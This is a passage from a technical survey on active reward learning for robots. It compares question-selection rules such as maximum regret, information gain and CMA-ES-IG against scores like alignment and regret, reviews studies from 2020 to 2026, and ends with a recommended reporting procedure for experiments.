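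Maximum regret, from the 2020 paper by Wilde and colleagues, is a rule for choosing questions that guard against the worst mistakes. It considers only trajectories that are best for some weights. Let A be the best trajectory under w_A and B the best under w_B. The rule adds the regret of taking B when w_A is true to the regret of taking A when w_B is true, then multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of w_A and w_B. The learner shows the pair with the highest product. The 2020 paper measured regret as a ratio of costs. Ellis and colleagues later used differences in reward, which simplifies the sum to (w_A − w_B) · (φ(A) − φ(B)), so a pair scores highly when both its weights and its features are far apart. For S and F with the two vectors above, the sum is 3 + 26 = 29. The rule excludes T and U because they are never the sole best choice.

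The two rules can choose different questions after a few answers. In the earlier three-answer run with an error-free tray user, both rules would follow the S–T question with S and F. All the weights that remain after that answer lead to S, so no pair has any regret and the maximum-regret rule has no basis for choosing another question. Information gain would select F and V next, because there is still a 10% chance that this user prefers F to V. In the earlier run, the answer to that third question raised the alignment almost to 1 but did not change the robot's route.

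Information gain is clearly better by alignment. The two rules reach the same regret in this room, but maximum regret does so with one fewer question. In the room with the slow detour G, both learners would still take S, but the maximum-regret learner's weights are only 5° from the border where its robot would switch to G.

### The 2020 comparison, scored in two ways

Wilde and colleagues ran both rules 200 times on each of three test beds, with ten questions per run. They scored the estimate after every question.

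| Test bed | Weight error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, 4 weights | Lower with information gain | About equal overall; maximum regret was ahead from question 2 to 8, information gain slightly ahead in the last two |
| Extended Driver | Little progress with either rule | Maximum regret near 0 in three quarters of runs by question 8; information gain still had a median of about 0.05 at question 10 |
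| Mobile robot, 19 weights | No difference, both poor | Maximum regret near 0 in almost all runs after 5 questions; information gain had a mean of about 0.15 at question 8 |

Information gain has lower weight error than maximum regret in Driver, and the two methods tie in the other two test beds. On path error, they tie in Driver and maximum regret does better in the other two.

The mobile robot shows most clearly why the scores disagree. Ten answers can't determine 19 weights, so any method will have a large weight error. But the robot only has to choose among the 5 to 32 stored paths for its start and goal, and five either-or answers can distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. Convergence after about five questions therefore matches an efficient search through the paths. Learning the weights accurately would take far more questions and wouldn't change the route.

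In Driver, the maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. The simulated user's probability of answering correctly averaged 0.94 for them and 0.84 for information-gain questions, so some of the early lead of maximum regret may come from more accurate answers. This can't be true of the mobile robot, where the probability was 0.99 for both rules.

In the driving tests, the two rules also chose from different candidate paths. Information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while maximum regret chose from the best paths for 200 sampled weight vectors. Wilde's group found that giving information gain the optimal paths too made no difference in these tests. For the mobile robot, random paths led to very poor results, so the group gave both rules the same stored paths, which makes that test the cleanest comparison of the two rules.

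The weakness is that the group scored each learner on the same task it had asked about. Maximum regret learned the mobile robot's route quickly, but in that experiment, path error on the training task didn't predict path error for other start-goal pairs. Its weights may therefore not produce a good route elsewhere in the building.

The mobile robot's results also depend on how the experimenter summarizes the runs. With information gain, the median path error fell to 0 at question 8, while the mean was still about 0.15. A paper that reported only medians could have concluded that the rules were equal after eight questions, although the robot still took a bad route for a sizable minority of users.

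### Choosing questions for a particular measure

Maximum regret needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and it serves only one purpose. Ellis and colleagues proposed a more general rule. The experimenter supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two reward functions are, and the learner picks questions that should bring its estimate close to the true reward function by that measure.

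Ideally, the learner would ask the question that makes its posterior samples most similar to the true weights. It doesn't know the true weights, so the rule lets one posterior sample w′ stand in for them and looks for the question after which the samples will be most similar to one another. The score of a question Q is

score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) × P(q | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w″)],

where q runs over the possible answers and w, w′ and w″ are independent draws from the current posterior. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. After an answer q, the probability of each sample changes by the factor P(q | Q, w) / P(q), and two samples bring two such factors. Weighting the result by the probability of getting that answer, P(q), cancels one of the two P(q) terms in the denominator. The learner can therefore draw one set of samples and use it to score every candidate question, with no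 need to update the posterior for each imaginary answer.

For the two-vector posterior above, let f be 0 if two vectors lead to the same tray route and −1 if they lead to different ones. Two random samples lead to different routes half the time, so the average of f starts at −0.5. Asking about S and T is expected to raise the average only to −0.46, while asking about S and F is expected to raise it to −0.05.

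The choice of f also determines when further questions stop being useful. Once the tray user has picked S over T and S over F, this f is 0 for every pair of remaining weights, so no question can improve it. With Kendall's tau as f, the learner would still ask where F belongs among T, U and V, and with the cosine it would keep asking as long as the answers could narrow the range of possible weight directions. Ellis's group showed that information gain is a special case in which f is the logarithm of a weight vector's posterior probability.

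Replacing the true weights with a posterior sample is safe only if the posterior is roughly right. If the learner assumes the wrong kind of user error, its samples can cluster around the wrong weights. The score is then near its maximum because the samples are similar to one another, even though the estimate is bad.

The group tested the rule in the synthetic experiment described earlier, scoring the learner in a target domain where the 15 features were distributed differently. They compared information gain with two versions of their rule, one built on log-likelihood and the other on the ρ-projection, over 50 random true weight vectors. Both versions beat information gain on both scores, and each did best on the score it was built for.

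That result supports choosing questions to improve the measure one cares about, but the comparison isn't entirely even. The group's rule computes f on trajectories from the target domain, which information gain doesn't use, so part of the advantage may come from knowing where the robot will work. The group didn't report the cosine for this experiment, so information gain might still have recovered the weights more accurately.

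A robot-feeding simulation gave a similar result for a reward that isn't a weighted sum. The learner asked about a Sawyer arm's movements to find out where a patient wants the spoon, and the group tested the learned reward on a different arm, a Jaco. Versions built on log-likelihood, EPIC and the ρ-projection each beat information gain on all three scores.

The exception was a text task. The researchers treated Reddit comments as trajectories, described each one by features such as readability, sentiment and relevance to the original post, and drew 50 random weight vectors to represent different ideas of good writing. The learner asked about comments from a veterinary forum, and the researchers tested it on a philosophy forum. Both versions again beat information gain, but the log-likelihood version also beat the ρ-projection version on the ρ-projection score, except in the early questions.

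The group suggested that the cause might be the rule's habit of picking the question that looks best now, without considering how that choice affects later ones. It also suggested that some measures may suit some domains better. Either way, designing a method around a measure doesn't guarantee that the method will score best on it, so experimenters still have to test this.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

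Dennler and colleagues reported both alignment and regret for information gain, CMA-ES, and their own method, CMA-ES-IG. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search that draws candidate trajectories from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution toward the ones the user ranks highest. CMA-ES-IG groups a larger batch of such candidates into clusters and shows the center of each cluster, so that the user can tell the options apart. Each simulated user ranked four trajectories at a time for 30 rounds. The table gives alignment and then regret, averaged over the rounds and over 100 users.

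| Method | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.928 / 0.116 | 0.849 / 0.332 | 0.606 / 1.243 | 0.374 / 2.115 |
| CMA-ES | 0.908 / 0.157 | 0.847 / 0.413 | 0.692 / 0.995 | 0.457 / 1.876 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.882 / 0.265 | 0.810 / 0.492 | 0.718 / 0.759 | 0.517 / 1.453 |

The methods ranked in the same order by alignment and by regret in every column. Information gain was best with up to 8 features, and CMA-ES-IG was best with 16 or more. The two measures also agreed in four simulated tasks with four features each (landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice), where information gain always came first on both.

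If the reachable features formed a ball, that would explain the agreement in the table, because alignment determines regret on a ball. The paper describes the feature space in this test as restricted to the unit ball. However, the mean regret of 2.115 exceeds 2, the largest regret possible on that ball when the true weights have a length of at most 1, so the features or the weights must have had a larger scale.

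The same paper shows a risk in applying one tolerance to two scores. The group tested whether CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 worse than the other methods in alignment and in regret on the four tasks. A difference of 0.03 is small for alignment, but information gain's regret in the face-design task was only 0.005, so a method could have seven times that regret and still pass. The paper reports that CMA-ES-IG passed in every task, but this doesn't fit its figures for voice design, where CMA-ES-IG trailed information gain by 0.051 in alignment and 0.065 in regret.

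The order of the methods did change on quality, the average true reward of the trajectories the user sees while teaching. CMA-ES-IG had the best quality in every test, including those where it was worst on alignment and regret. Information gain does poorly on quality because it picks trajectories that are nearly tied under the learned weights. As the learned weights approach the true ones, those trajectories all earn a reward near zero, so the robot seems to make no progress.

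Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach one robot to hand over objects and another to express emotions through gestures. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 2 for the best, they gave CMA-ES-IG an average of 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. The tasks had four and six features, and information gain had been the most accurate method in simulations with those numbers of features. The participants reported how well the robots seemed to adapt and how easy the teaching was, but they didn't rate the robots' final behavior. The study therefore provides good evidence about people's experience of teaching with each method, but no evidence about which method learned best.

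Mirenzi and Admoni could compute alignment and regret for real people because they showed each of their 101 participants a picture of the correct table setting. The earlier comparison of corrections with summaries left out a third condition, in which the robot said nothing about what it had learned. The next table gives the effect size d, the average within-participant difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

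| Comparison | Final alignment | Regret removed by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections against no statement | d = 0.30, p = 0.006 | d = 0.24, p = 0.038 |
| Corrections against summaries | d = 0.24, p = 0.018 | d = 0.07, p = 0.476 |

Corrections came first on both scores, but only alignment separates them from summaries. If the differences are normally distributed, an effect of 0.24 means that about 59% of participants did better with corrections, and an effect of 0.07 means about 53%. The participants made real teaching mistakes that a simulated teacher wouldn't make. But they were teaching an assigned goal, so the study can't show how well the method would learn people's own preferences, which they may struggle to express.

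A third comparison comes from learning by demonstration in small grid worlds. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) separates two goals an experimenter might have and proposes a rule for choosing demonstrations for each. One goal is to learn the reward itself, for instance to understand what motivates mice in a maze. The rule for this goal, Reward-EIG, selects the demonstration expected to give the most information about the reward. The other goal is to produce a policy that has small regret with high probability. Its rule, PAC-EIG, selects the demonstration expected to give the most information about where the current policy loses reward.

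In a 10 × 10 grid where the robot always started in one of two cells, a version of PAC-EIG that gave more weight to the cells the robot visits often had zero regret by step 50. Reward-EIG and an older rule, which queries the starting cells where the policy risks the largest loss, were competitive at reducing uncertainty about the reward but had higher regret. PAC-EIG without the weighting did no better than Reward-EIG, so the advantage came from the weighting. In an 8 × 8 grid with a random starting cell, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG performed about equally well on both measures, presumably because the robot could need any part of the grid.

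Bajgar and colleagues scored reward learning by the entropy of the posterior instead of the cosine. Entropy measures how certain the learner is, but a learner can be certain and wrong. This matters less in this experiment because the learner knew exactly how noisy the demonstrator was. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the results don't show whether the ranking would hold if people made errors that the model doesn't describe.

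Not every recent comparison reports alignment. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that first learns from demonstrations in which the person neglected some features, then asks questions to fill the gaps. Its main score is the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights rank highest, divided by the range of true rewards over the test set. This score needs no planner, and because it averages over 20 trajectories, it changes less abruptly than regret. The averaging can also hide a serious mistake at the top of the ranking. For the tray robot, the two routes ranked highest under the near estimate have an average true reward of 2.5, and the two ranked highest under the far estimate have an average of 6.5. These averages differ by only 4, while the regrets differ by 15.

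Their simulations also show that the ranking of methods can depend on the number of questions. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, telling the simulated user which feature to focus on helped at first, but the score later declined. The answers gave a lot of information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others.

In one study, researchers told 12 participants the task's objectives. A starting estimate that discarded the unreliable weights improved the score (p < 0.001), and so did the explanations. But the participants' rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.231), and the version with the better starting estimate and no explanations had the worst average rank. As in the study by Dennler's group, people's opinions of a teaching session were a poor guide to what the robot had learned.

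### A reporting procedure

The following procedure suits an experiment with simulated users. It costs little beyond what most experimenters already compute.

1. State the purpose, and name the main score before running the experiment. For a robot that will repeat a few known tasks, use regret in those tasks. For a robot that will move to new tasks, use regret in tasks that the learner hasn't asked about. If people will read the weights as a description of the user, use alignment. If the learned reward will sort options or predict answers, use ranking agreement. When one method chooses its questions by a version of the main score, say so, and add a score that none of the methods optimizes.

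2. Give alignment with its chance level. The reader also needs the formula (the cosine of the mean or the mean of the cosines), the scaling of the features, the distribution of the users' true weights and the alignment before any questions. With weights from the sphere, a random guess reaches information gain's 0.928 with 4 features 1.1% of the time and its 0.374 with 32 features 1.6% of the time. The two scores are therefore about equally unlikely to arise by luck, though an alignment of 0.374 still means an angular error of 68°. With weights from a box, the learner's score before any questions is the more demanding baseline.

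3. Report regret over several unseen tasks, with its spread and worst case. Run every method on the same users and tasks, so that differences between methods don't come from an easier draw. Give the mean, the median and the share of runs with no regret, since a few bad runs can hide behind a median of zero. Over the three tray rooms, the near estimate has a mean regret of 5 and a worst case of 15, and the far estimate has a mean of 11.3 and a worst case of 34. The number of tasks limits what the worst case can reveal. To have a 95% chance of including at least one task of a kind that makes up 1% of all tasks, an experimenter needs about 300 tasks. If the regrets come from tasks of very different sizes, divide each by the range of true rewards in its task.

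4. Report ranking agreement on a named set of trajectories. Naming the set means describing how the program generated the trajectories, how many it kept and what it filtered out, preferably with the set itself published. Merker's group, for example, interpolated between 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, added ten smooth deformations to each path, and held back a fifth of the resulting 50,000 trajectories for testing. If the robot will work somewhere else, draw the set from there. A second score on the best tenth of the set, ranked by true reward, shows whether the mistakes lie among trajectories that the robot might choose.

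5. Check the planner. For each learned weight vector, compare the trajectory that the planner returned with the truly best one, using the learned weights. If the truly best trajectory scores higher, the planner has failed, and the regret from that run measures the planner as well as the learner. Report how often this happens for each method, because one method's estimates may be harder to plan with than another's. Negative regrets belong in the same count. If a method also uses the planner to choose its questions, as maximum regret does, score the final behavior with a separate search that starts from different points. Otherwise a route that the planner always misses will be absent from both the questions and the test.
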